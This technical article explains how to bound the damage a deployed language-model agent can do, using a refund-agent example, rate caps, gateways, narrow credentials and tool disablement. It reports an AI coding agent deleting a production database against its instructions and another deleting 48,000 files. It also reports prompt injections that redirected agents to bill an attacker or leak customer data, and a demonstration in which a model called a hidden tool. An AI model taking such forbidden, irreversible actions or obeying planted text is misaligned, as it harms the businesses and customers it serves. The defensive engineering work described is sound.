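# Blast-radius limits and selective disablement for deployed language-model components

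## Where a language model sits in a deployed system

Blast-radius limits and selective disablement are engineering methods for containing the harm that a language model can do inside a larger software system. A component's blast radius is the most damage it can do, given its permissions and limits, before someone or something stops it. Selective disablement means switching off one of the component's capabilities, such as issuing refunds, while the rest of the system keeps running. Companies need these methods because they now connect language models to databases, payment systems and mailboxes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) explains that a model that only emits text may misinform its reader, while one with access to email or a database can turn bad output into an action outside the conversation.

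A *language-model component* is the part of a deployed system in which a language model produces text, decisions or tool calls that other parts act on. Its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, the documents retrieved for it and the tools it can use. A company can change any of the last three without changing the model.

An online shop might use a support agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, search the shop's policy pages, issue a refund and send an email. It handles 10,000 conversations a day, and in 500 of them the customer asks for a refund. A person handles the 200 refunds above $100. The agent issues the other 300 automatically, at an average of $60 each, so it refunds about $18,000 a day without human review.

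### The path of one request

A customer writes to an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The message first reaches ordinary web software, which has logged the customer in and can look up the account's orders. At this point, before the model runs, the shop can restrict which messages reach the model, and the restriction doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The software then assembles the prompt from the shop's written instructions, the customer's message, any retrieved policy text and a list of tools. An instruction such as "never refund an order twice" works only if the model follows it, which models do not reliably do. The software can also leave the refund tool off the list, and this does not depend on the model following an instruction. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a setting that limits a request to a subset of the available tools. However,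 leaving a tool off the list does not by itself block calls to it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a hidden tool that remains callable still needs a check where the call runs.

The model now produces either text for the customer or a *tool call*, a structured request for ordinary software to run a named function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The shop's code reads the request, runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which may then request another. For the kettle, the sequence might be an order lookup, a policy search and then a refund.

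Software can restrict the form of these requests without the model's cooperation. OpenAI's strict mode holds a tool call to the fields and types that the developer declared, but it would still accept a $600 refund request on a $60 order. The shop gains more by taking fields away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the application already has, and gives the example of a refund function whose order number comes from code. This design prevents the model from choosing the wrong order, though it can still request a refund at the wrong time.

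The next component is the *gateway*, software between the model and its tools. Every tool call must pass through it, and it can refuse any of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for securing agents on server clusters, treats this boundary as the most important point of control because a proposal becomes an action there. The shop's gateway fetches the order from the shop's own database and applies *fixed rules*, ordinary program logic that gives the same output for the same input (also called deterministic logic). The rules check whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the shop has already refunded it, and whether the amount is above $100.

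The gateway can run all of these checks without relying on the model, provided it gets its facts from another source. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway built this way and tested on retail, airline and telecom tasks. It checks trusted records for the customer's consent, so model output stating that the customer agreed does not satisfy the rule.

Cloud companies sell gateways of this kind. AWS made one generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, rules can apply to the current call alone or also take account of the session so far, for instance to keep a running total under a budget. Amazon's sample rule at launch blocked refunds above $1,000. A gateway can also hold a call until a person approves or denies it. The Model Context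 Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

A gateway's position determines what it can check. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compares four places: a wrapper inside the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. The wrapper can inspect every argument but not the network destination, while the proxy can inspect the destination and the request body but not the tool's definition. Shaw ran one policy at all four places in a system Shaw built, and the decisions agreed in 1,865 comparisons. Separately, one defect made the hook skip the policy entirely for a certain kind of unusual argument.

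What happened next depended on whether the gateway was set to fail closed or fail open. A fail-closed gateway refuses a call when it has no usable decision, and a fail-open gateway lets the call through. Shaw's system defaulted to fail-open with an alert, which seems like the wrong choice for a tool that pays out money.

A gateway also covers only the calls that pass through it. Some tools, such as web search and code execution, can run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic explains that these calls have usually finished by the time the application sees them. The deployer controls such tools mainly by choosing whether to enable them.

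Once the gateway admits the refund, software presents the payment service with a credential, which is a key or token that the service accepts. The model never needs to hold the credential, and in the design of Millstone and colleagues it stays behind the gateway. The credential limits what any call can do, whatever the model produces, but that limit tends to be broad. A token that can refund the kettle can probably refund every other order too. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends giving tokens only the access the tools need and separating write access from read access. If the shop's lookup tool has a read-only token, no sequence of lookups can alter an order.

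The payment service is the last component that can block the refund, and it too can do so without relying on the model. For example, it can reject a refund larger than the original payment. An earlier version of the tool standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires tool servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

Many tools don't enforce the rules that govern their use. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline benchmark in which the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even when the fare rules forbid it. Putting four fixed rules in front of such tools raised the success rate of an agent running gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one rule. The same approach added little in a retail domain whose tools already enforced their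 own conditions. A gateway is therefore probably most useful in front of older internal systems whose builders relied on trained staff to know the rules.

Finally, the result returns to the model, which writes a reply. Software can strip fields from the result before the model receives them, and it can filter the reply or replace it with a template. These controls also work without the model's cooperation, but free text is hard to check. In experiments by Millstone and colleagues, four final answers reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the model's context. The shop's agent could likewise promise a refund that no tool call made. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. An operator who reads only the replies will miss unjustified calls that lead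 to a correct answer.

### Crashing and misbehaving

Suppose the model behind the agent goes down. Requests time out, error counts climb and refunds stop. The wait hurts the shop, but no money leaves it, and ordinary monitoring picks up the errors. Now suppose the model starts to treat every complaint as grounds for a refund. The agent answers as fast as before. Each refund is for a real order and a valid amount, the payment service returns a success code, and the customer receives a polite message. Unlike a crashed component, a faulty one keeps acting, and its calls can be wrong even though they succeed technically.

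In the airline benchmark of Reddy and colleagues, 78% of the gpt-4o-mini agent's observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error. The benchmark's permissive tools raise that share, so it should not be applied to systems with stricter tools. The agent was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 29.6% of single runs, but only 8% of tasks succeeded in all five attempts, so one passing test is weak evidence that the agent will handle the next customer's request correctly.

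The model also does not reliably detect errors in tool results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Instructing the agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

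A warning from outside the model seems to help if the model can also decline to answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents that received a warning still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, and that a short prompt allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%.

It is harder to establish how long such a fault can last in a live system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, and the system had a single human operator, so the figures describe how silent failures end but not how common they are. A shop with an accounts department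 would presumably notice missing money in less than 60 days, though it could still lose a lot in 13 hours.

The faults themselves come from four sources:

- Model error: the model misreads the returns policy and refunds an item that the policy excludes, although nothing in its input misled it.
- A changed model or prompt: the provider ships a new version, or a colleague edits one line of the instructions, and behaviour shifts in every conversation at once.
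- Bad retrieved data: the model works faithfully from a wrong document, as when an error page slipped into a cache in Wu's system and the model wrote it up as an industry crisis.
- Hostile input: someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, as in a retail example from Sankar and colleagues where a note inside a tool's output led the agent to bill an attacker's gift card.

The sources differ in how many refunds they affect. An isolated misreading costs the shop one refund, while a bad prompt edit can affect all 300 refunds in a day. Controls on the path work without anyone diagnosing the cause. For example, a gateway that blocks a second refund on the same order does so whether the request came from an attack or a typing mistake.

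### Preventing faults and bounding their effects

Engineers of dependable systems have long distinguished fault prevention from fault tolerance. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists both among the means of making a system trustworthy. For a language-model component, prevention includes better training, clearer prompts and cleaner documents. Some bad outputs will still occur, and bounding restricts what they can do.

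Prevention alone doesn't limit how much damage the shop suffers when it fails. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model never to do something yields a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the inputs. If a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. On the shop's ordinary traffic of 300 refunds a day, that error rate means three mistakes a day, which the shop could tolerate. But nobody can say what the rate will be after a prompt change.

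Bounding alone has the opposite weakness. A wrong $60 refund on a real order passes every rule in the gateway, and the shop can catch more of these errors only by tightening the rules until they block legitimate work. In an extreme case, Sankar and colleagues tested small Qwen models with no permission to write anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Finer rules block less legitimate work. In trials by Millstone and colleagues, forbidden disclosures and actions fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, while the share of fulfilled tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. A deployer therefore wants bounds that limit the damage when prevention fails, and prevention good enough that they are seldom needed.

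Four methods limit the damage the model can do, and all of them run in software outside it. A *standing limit* is a restriction that is always in force, such as a cap on the total the agent may refund in a day. *Selective disablement* would switch off the refund tool when something looks wrong, while the agent continues to look up orders and answer questions. A *state bypass* keeps requests from reaching the model while the system is in a named condition, such as when the order database is being restored from a backup. *Case routing* sends a defined class of requests to fixed rules or human review instead of the model, as the shop already does with its 200 refunds above $100.

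## Blast radius and the limits set in advance

A component's blast radius is a worst-case measure. The term comes from infrastructure work, where it describes how far a failure spreads, such as which other services break when a load balancer does. *Agent Blast Radius*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, applies it to the worst action that an agent's tools and permissions allow, on the assumption that the agent will sometimes choose wrongly.

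The blast radius does not depend on how likely a failure is. *Risk* combines the chance of a failure with the harm it would do, so a better prompt lowers the online shop's risk if it makes wrong refunds rarer. The blast radius stays the same because the agent can still issue the same refunds when the prompt fails. *Severity* is how bad one failure is. A single mistaken $60 refund is not severe, even if the agent could have issued thousands. *Attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can get at the system. If the shop lets the agent read attached photos, attackers gain a new place to hide instructions, but the amount of money they can reach doesn't change. Raising the refund ceiling from $100 to $1,000 increases the blast radius without expanding the attack surface.

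Authors do not use these terms consistently. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) measures attack surface by counting the risky tools a model can see at a given step, which is closer to a count of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses "blast radius" for the distance between two actions in a company's hierarchy, which does not measure damage. Neither measure gives the dollar figure a shop needs to know how much money it could lose.

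### An estimate in dollars

When harm comes from many similar actions, the shop can estimate the blast radius by multiplication:

blast radius = rate of harmful actions × time to stop × largest harm per action

If the total is also capped, the blast radius is the smaller of the cap and this product. The time to stop runs from the first harmful action to the last, so it includes the minutes before anyone notices.

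Suppose a colleague edits the support agent's prompt, and the agent begins to refund every past order on a customer's account instead of only the order in question. Each refund passes the gateway's rules because the order belongs to the customer, has no earlier refund and is below $100. The shop receives about seven conversations a minute, and each account has eight or nine orders, so the agent issues about 60 refunds a minute. The refunds average $60, and the shop takes 40 minutes to stop them, so it loses 60 × 40 × $60 = $144,000. The agent normally refunds about $500 in 40 minutes.

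Strictly, the blast radius is $240,000 rather than $144,000, because the gateway permits up to $100, not $60, for each of the 2,400 refunds.

A rate limit of 5 refunds a minute lets only 200 refunds through in 40 minutes. The loss falls to $12,000, or $20,000 if every refund reaches the ceiling. This limit is still loose, at 24 times the shop's average rate. The shop could tighten it, but a very low limit per minute would block honest requests that happened to arrive together.

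A cap over a longer period allows such bursts and still limits the total. The agent normally refunds $750 an hour, so the shop might set a rolling hourly cap of $3,000, four times the normal amount. Before each refund, the gateway adds up the refunds of the last 60 minutes and blocks the new one if it would take the total above $3,000. The faulty agent reaches the cap in 50 refunds, which takes less than a minute. The gateway then blocks all other refunds, including those owed to about eight customers, who have to wait.

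| Limit in force during the 40 minutes | Loss at $60 a refund | Loss at $100 a refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | $144,000 | $240,000 |
| 5 refunds a minute | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| $3,000 per clock hour | up to $6,000 | up to $6,000 |
| $3,000 in any 60 minutes | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The clock-hour row shows why the window should roll. A simpler gateway keeps one running total and resets it to zero at the start of each hour. If the fault begins at 2:59, the agent refunds $3,000 before the hour ends and another $3,000 just after 3:00, so the shop loses $6,000 in about two minutes. A rolling window only requires the gateway to store the time and amount of each recent refund, which for this shop is a short list.

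An hourly cap limits the loss to $3,000 only if the shop stops the fault within the hour. The shortest silent failure that Wu documented lasted 13 hours, and over that time the same cap would allow $39,000 in losses. A second cap over any 24 hours, set at 1.5 times a normal day's refunds, would limit that loss to $27,000.

The gateway has to add each refund amount to the total before it sends the call. If it waits for the payment service to answer, 20 calls that arrive together can all pass the check against the same old total, and the shop may pay out up to $2,000 more than the cap. The total must also cover the whole component. Some gateways keep a budget for each session, but with this fault each customer has a new session with only a few refunds, so a session budget might never take effect.

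### One call in nine seconds

Multiplying a rate by a time underestimates the damage when the first action is already disastrous. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates one such case to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database with the reservations of PocketOS's customers. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews's *AI coding assistant wipes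 company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026).

The agent deleted the database despite instructions that prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Railway, which hosted the database, reported in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway's API a single command to delete the volume. The token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account. The API carried out the command at once, as it would have for any script.

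Only limits set before the call could have reduced the damage. Nobody could have noticed, decided and acted within nine seconds, and faster detection after the call would not have helped, because that single call did all the damage. When a single action causes the harm, the blast radius is at least the largest harm one action can do, however short the time to stop.

Railway had several such limits, but the agent's route avoided most of them. The company offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create. It also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if they had made it in the dashboard. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared on 13 April, an employee explains, quoting the documentation, that deletion through the API is immediate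 and permanent. Because this behaviour was documented, PocketOS could in principle have planned for it.

One limit that did hold was Railway's disaster backups, which were kept at another site. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact. The severity of the incident was therefore well below the blast radius. PocketOS lost more than a day of service but recovered its data, whereas the agent could have used the token to delete everything else in the account too.

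A similar case from September 2026 calls for a different limit. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, again too fast for a person to interrupt. But each file was a small part of the loss, so a limit of 100 deletions an hour would have saved nearly all of them. The limit has to count files, not commands, because one command can delete a whole directory.

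### Narrow permissions

Permissions determine which harms are possible. tianpan.co suggests checking, for each of an agent's tools, what the worst result of a call with wrong parameters would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the agent needs the tool. The shop might find that its email tool can write to any address, although the agent only needs to write to the customer it is talking to, and that its refund tool accepts any number of orders per conversation. If the shop allowed one refund per conversation, the bad prompt edit would produce about seven refunds a minute instead of 60. Even without a rate limit or a cap, the loss over 40 minutes would fall from $144,000 to about $17,000. Customers with two broken items would then need a person's help.

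A permission can also depend on the step the agent has reached. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents that write a full plan before carrying it out. In one example, the agent plans to calculate a total and then email it. During the calculation the software provides only the calculator, so text planted in the data cannot make the agent send an email at that point. Planted text can still end up in the planned email. The paper is a design guide and does not test how well this works.

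Iyer and Suresh Babu tested a version of the idea called *risk-aware causal gating*. For each tool, developers write down which facts must hold before it can run, which facts it produces, how risky it is, and which authorization it needs. At every step, software searches for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal and shows the model only what comes next in that sequence. A risky tool stays unavailable until the required authorization exists as a recorded fact. When a user asks the agent to answer an email, for example, the model sees the search tool, then the reading tool, then the drafting tool. The sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can supply the authorization, the software withholds the tool and asks a person to step in.

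The search needs some way to weigh a short dangerous route against a longer safe one. Each route gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk points

Reading adds no risk points, a reversible change adds 1, and an irreversible action adds 4. A route's score is its number of steps plus its risk points multiplied by λ, a weight the operator chooses, and the software picks the route with the lowest score. A single irreversible step scores 1 + 4λ and a harmless route of three steps scores 3, so the software picks the harmless route when λ is above 0.5. If λ is too low, the software picks the irreversible step and gets stuck, because the agent isn't authorized to take it.

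Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools. They first tested a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction if the tool for it is visible, which is the worst case for any defence. With all tools visible, 26 of them risky, the attacks always succeeded. Filtering tools by usefulness alone cut the attack success rate to 25%, and risk-aware gating cut it to zero. At λ = 2 the agent still completed every task. At λ = 0.5 it completed 89%, and failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. They then replaced the scripted agent with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Attack success fell from 25% to zero for every model. The models completed all the tasks that required authorization and used about 17% more tokens than with filtering by usefulness alone.

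The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot call a tool that the software refuses to run. The 25% also follows from how the test was built, because 20 of the 80 attack tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The more useful finding is that the models could still finish their work while the software withheld tools, at least on tasks whose tool descriptions were correct. Writing correct descriptions for a real company's tools is probably the hard part, and the benchmark does not measure it.

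The method also depends on where the authorization comes from. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let planted text forge the authorization fact, the attack success rate returned to 25%. The shop would therefore have to record a customer's consent from a button on its website, never from the conversation. The method doesn't limit how an agent uses a tool once it is available. The agent can still request the wrong refund amount or refund too many orders, so the shop still needs its caps.

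### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential limits how long a leaked or forgotten key can be used. The token at PocketOS sat in a file on a developer's machine, where the agent found it during an unrelated task. If the token had expired after ten minutes, Railway's interface would most likely have rejected the call. Expiry does much less against a fault during a running session, because the credential is still valid and the damage can happen quickly. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds.

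A credential can also limit the number of calls. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both limits in "capability tokens". The software around the model issues one token for each tool at the start of a session. A call goes through only if its token exists, has not expired and has uses left. In the paper's tests, each token lasted 600 seconds and allowed 50 calls.

The design also sorts tools into five risk tiers: reading, writing, executing code, using the network, and destroying data. Each time the system detects an attack, it lowers the highest permitted tier by one, removing destructive tools first and eventually leaving only reading. After five safe actions in a row, it restores one tier. A second layer filters incoming text, a third checks each proposed call, and a fourth restores an earlier saved state after an attack.

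For the shop, the default limit of 50 calls would be far too high. It allows $5,000 in refunds per conversation, and with about 280 conversations in 40 minutes, the theoretical maximum is close to $1.4 million. The faulty agent makes only eight or nine refunds per conversation, so it would never reach the limit. A limit of one or two would greatly reduce the losses. However, a per-session limit caps the total damage from a component only if the number of sessions is also limited.

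Lin and colleagues evaluated the full system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and simulated tools. In a standard setup, where one agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7%, and task completion fell by only one percentage point. In a setup where a second agent criticises the first one's actions, unsafe behaviour fell from 45.0% to 26.3%, but completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this loss to blocked unsafe actions, but that explanation may be incomplete, because completion fell even further in the runs without any attack, from 81.5% to 69.5%. In the same setup, a plain safety policy in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour to 31.9% while completion rose to 91.8%, so much of the safety gain seems achievable without the loss in completion.

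These figures measure how often the agent did something unsafe, not how much damage it could do. They also cover all four layers together, so the tokens' contribution can't be separated out. A prompt policy also makes unsafe actions less frequent, but it places no upper limit on what the chat agent can do if it ignores the policy. The token limits the agent's actions even in the 28.7% of runs that remained unsafe.

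### Limiting how many customers a fault reaches

*Isolation of customers* means that the agent cannot access one customer's records during a conversation with another. The shop could issue a credential for each conversation that works only for the logged-in customer's account. An attacker who takes control of that conversation can damage only the attacker's own account. Isolation does not limit the damage from the bad prompt edit, which affects every conversation separately and still costs $144,000. Isolation also has to cover credentials. If PocketOS had kept a separate database for each rental company, the agent's token would still have opened all of them.

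*Staged rollout* limits the damage from faults that a change introduces. The shop gives the new prompt to 5% of conversations first and to the rest only after a trial period. The faulty version then issues 3 refunds a minute instead of 60, and over 40 minutes the loss is $7,200. A smaller fault can take longer to notice, which reduces the benefit. If the shop took 20 times as long to find it, the rollout would save nothing. Here the fault is still easy to notice, because 3 refunds a minute is more than ten times the shop's normal rate.

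The trial has to run long enough for the fault to appear. A prompt that goes wrong only for returns after a holiday will pass a trial in October. Staged rollout also does not protect against causes that affect both the old and new versions, such as a wrong policy document or a hostile message. The shop can stage a new version of the model itself only if its provider lets it choose which version to call.

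### Dry run and undo

In a *dry run*, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. The shop could run the new prompt for a day with the refund tool in this mode while the old prompt serves the customers. If the old prompt issues 300 refunds that day and the new one proposes many thousands, the shop finds the fault without paying any of the refunds the new prompt proposed. Railway's product has a similar mode for changes to a customer's systems. It collects the changes in a list for review and applies none of them until the user deploys the list.

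tianpan.co describes dry run as a mode in which the agent explains what it would do. That version is weaker, because the explanation comes from the same model that may be wrong. Cursor's agent later wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A dry run based on the agent's own explanation would probably have repeated the guess, while a report from Railway's interface could have listed the production database. Someone also has to read the report. A dry run with no reviewer only delays the action.

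*Undo* accepts the action and keeps it reversible for a while. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface can now be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already could be. The shop can build the same protection by holding each refund for two hours before sending it to the payment service. If it finds the fault after 40 minutes, it can cancel all 2,400 refunds and lose no money, but it has to explain the cancellations to the many customers who have already received confirmations.

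The undo period has to be longer than the time to stop. If a fault runs unnoticed for 13 hours and refunds are delayed by two hours, the shop can cancel only the refunds from the last two hours. The agent must also be unable to remove the undo. The deletion at PocketOS spread to the volume's backups and made them look unavailable to the customer, and Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well. Emails are harder because the shop cannot recall a delivered message. It can only hold messages before sending them, which slows down a live conversation.

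### Secrets, shared faults and combined permissions

The estimate assumes that each action does a limited amount of harm, which may not hold when an action leaks a secret. In one test run described by Lin and colleagues, a user asks the agent to share a file of customer names, email addresses and phone numbers with a marketing agency. The file contains planted instructions to send its contents to an outside address. The unprotected agent does so in a single email, which a limit of one email a minute would have allowed. No one can predict what the recipient will do with the list.

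Someone with a leaked credential can act without going through the agent or the gateway, so the shop's caps on the agent don't apply to them, and switching off the agent doesn't stop them. The credential can expire, however, and the shop can cancel it. The shop can't cancel leaked data such as a customer's phone number, so the only effective limits for that data are on what the agent can read and where it can send it. If the lookup tool returns one customer's order and the email tool writes only to that customer, a leak through email reaches only the person whose data it is.

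Separate limits on many agents also understate the possible loss when the agents can all fail from the same cause. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of its support agent, each with an hourly cap of $3,000. The copies use the same model and prompt, so the bad edit affects all ten within the same minute. The shop loses $30,000, although no copy exceeds its cap.

Dividing the cap gives each copy $300 an hour, which brings the total back to $3,000 but makes the limit easier to hit by chance. A copy handles only one or two refunds in an average hour but will sometimes get six. If refunds arrive at random and cost $60 each, one of the ten copies will refuse an honest customer about every other day. A shared $3,000 cap would almost never do so, because busy hours at some copies are largely offset by quiet hours at others. The shop should therefore keep one count at the gateway or the payment account,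 which all refunds pass through.

Agents can also combine permissions that look harmless individually. Suppose the shop replaces the staff who handle refunds above $100 with a second agent, which approves a refund if the support agent's case notes justify it. Writing a note moves no money, and the approving agent follows its rules. Yet a faulty or manipulated support agent can now bypass the limits on its own refund tool and obtain refunds far above $100 by writing that the customer sent proof of damage.

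Parisel offers a formal way to search for such combinations. Two agents are connected if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages directly. The theory then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can influence. This is deliberately pessimistic, since influencing another agent does not amount to controlling it. The patterns the theory flags include an agent that can influence whoever approves its access, as with the shop's notes, and a group of connected agents whose combined permissions span two areas that company policy keeps apart, such as finance and production systems.

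To keep the number of connections manageable, Parisel ignores those where the distance between the two agents' resources is below a chosen threshold. This distance depends on how far up the company's hierarchy the smallest unit containing both resources is, and it increases by up to a factor of two for sensitive resources. In Parisel's worked example, two resources in the same finance team are about 0.014 apart, and a finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.22 apart. The threshold is also about 0.22, so the analysis keeps only connections that cross a departmental boundary or a wider one.

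This choice would miss the shop's problem because both of its agents work on customer-service records, so the distance between them is small and their connection is not counted. The measure also gives a distance of zero between two actions on the same resource, even if one reads it and the other deletes it. Parisel states that the measure does not capture how severe an operation is. The theory comes with a worked example but has not been tested by experiment. The measure seems better suited to finding unexpected links between distant departments than to deciding how much money is at stake.

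Limits that classify tools one at a time also miss tools that are safe alone but dangerous in sequence, as Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge of their own risk levels. The shop can get some protection without predicting every sequence by placing a cap where the harm occurs. A daily limit on the payment account caps the total refunded each day, regardless of which agents took part or what they wrote to each other.

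## Disabling a single tool

Even with the hourly cap, the faulty support agent costs the shop $3,000 every hour until someone ends the fault. The shop can stop the losses without closing the support chat by disabling the refund tool. Disabling a tool makes every call from the component to that tool fail, from a chosen moment until someone reverses the change, while the component's other tools keep working. AWS recommends this in its guidance on building agents, under *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, on the grounds that taking a whole agent offline over one faulty feature is disproportionate.

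The shop could make the change at six places on the path of a request.

| Where | What still gets through | When it takes effect | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Any refund call the model makes anyway | Next model request | Cached processing of the prompt |
| List of tools sent to the model | Refund calls by name, if no later check stops them | Next model request | Cached processing, and conversations that already used the tool |
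| Choice of tool during generation | Refund calls from other models or programs | Next model request | Some cached processing, depending on the provider |
| Gateway | Calls it has already admitted, and calls that avoid it | When the new rule reaches the gateway, in seconds or minutes | Conversations in the middle of a refund |
| Credential | Calls already accepted, and calls with another credential | Next call, or when the old token expires | Everything else that uses the credential |
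| Payment service | Refunds it has already accepted | Next call | Refunds by staff, unless it can block a single caller |

Operators can instruct the model not to call a refund tool, remove the tool from its list, or constrain generation to exclude the call, but these measures all work by changing what the model produces. Blocking the call at the gateway, revoking the tool's credential, or disabling refunds in the payment service can stop a refund whatever the model produces. This matters during a fault, when the model's output has gone wrong.

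### Telling the model to stop

The easiest change is to add a line to the prompt telling the agent not to issue refunds. In the shop's case, that line would be in the same prompt as the faulty edit, and the model would have to follow one and ignore the other.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well models follow such instructions. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 tasks written to induce a model to use a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. The model had between 71 and 182 tools available. Uppala compared three conditions: all tools visible with no guidance, all tools visible with a prompt that listed the allowed ones and forbade the rest, and only the allowed tools visible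 because a proxy had removed the others.

| Share of tasks with a forbidden call | No guidance | Allowed list in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The 48.5–68.5% in the first column is the rate for models given no instructions about access. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, misstate it as the rate under control by prompt alone, and Uppala's own abstract wrongly describes the models as explicitly instructed. Including the list in the prompt helped a good deal with two of the models but only a little with Qwen. When a request only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 58% of tasks with the list in its prompt and 52% without it.

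The rates in the middle column are probably too high for ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to call some tool on every task. In a second test, which let them decline, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no allowed tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the list in its prompt made no tool call 99% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama. All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would call a disallowed tool.

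The zeros hold for any model because the proxy never shows the model a forbidden tool and checks every call again before passing it on. Filtering had no consistent effect on allowed tasks. Compared with the unguided condition, success on these tasks rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama and fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen, although the proxy refused no permitted calls.

### Calls to a tool that is not on the list

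The proxy's second check is necessary because a model can call a tool that nobody offered it. Czapla (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *The unauthorized tool call problem*. The software offered the model one tool, which reads web pages. The same program also contained a function called `read_secret`, which it did not offer to the model. According to the system prompt, tools the user imports become available. Czapla then sent a line of import code and told the model it could use `read_secret`. When Czapla asked for it, the model called the function, and it ran. Czapla had switched off the software library's check on tool names for the demonstration.

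An accidental case prompted the demonstration. In a coding environment made by Czapla's company, Answer.AI, Claude 4.5 called an unlisted function that adds notes, and a new note appeared.

Such calls seem to be rare. Czapla reports that models refuse nearly every time, and a plain request for the hidden function failed. But the result depends on small details. Adding an exclamation mark after the remark was enough to make Opus refuse, and changing the library name in the import line made it call the function again. A shop that sees only refusals in a few tests therefore knows little about how its agent will behave in 10,000 conversations a day.

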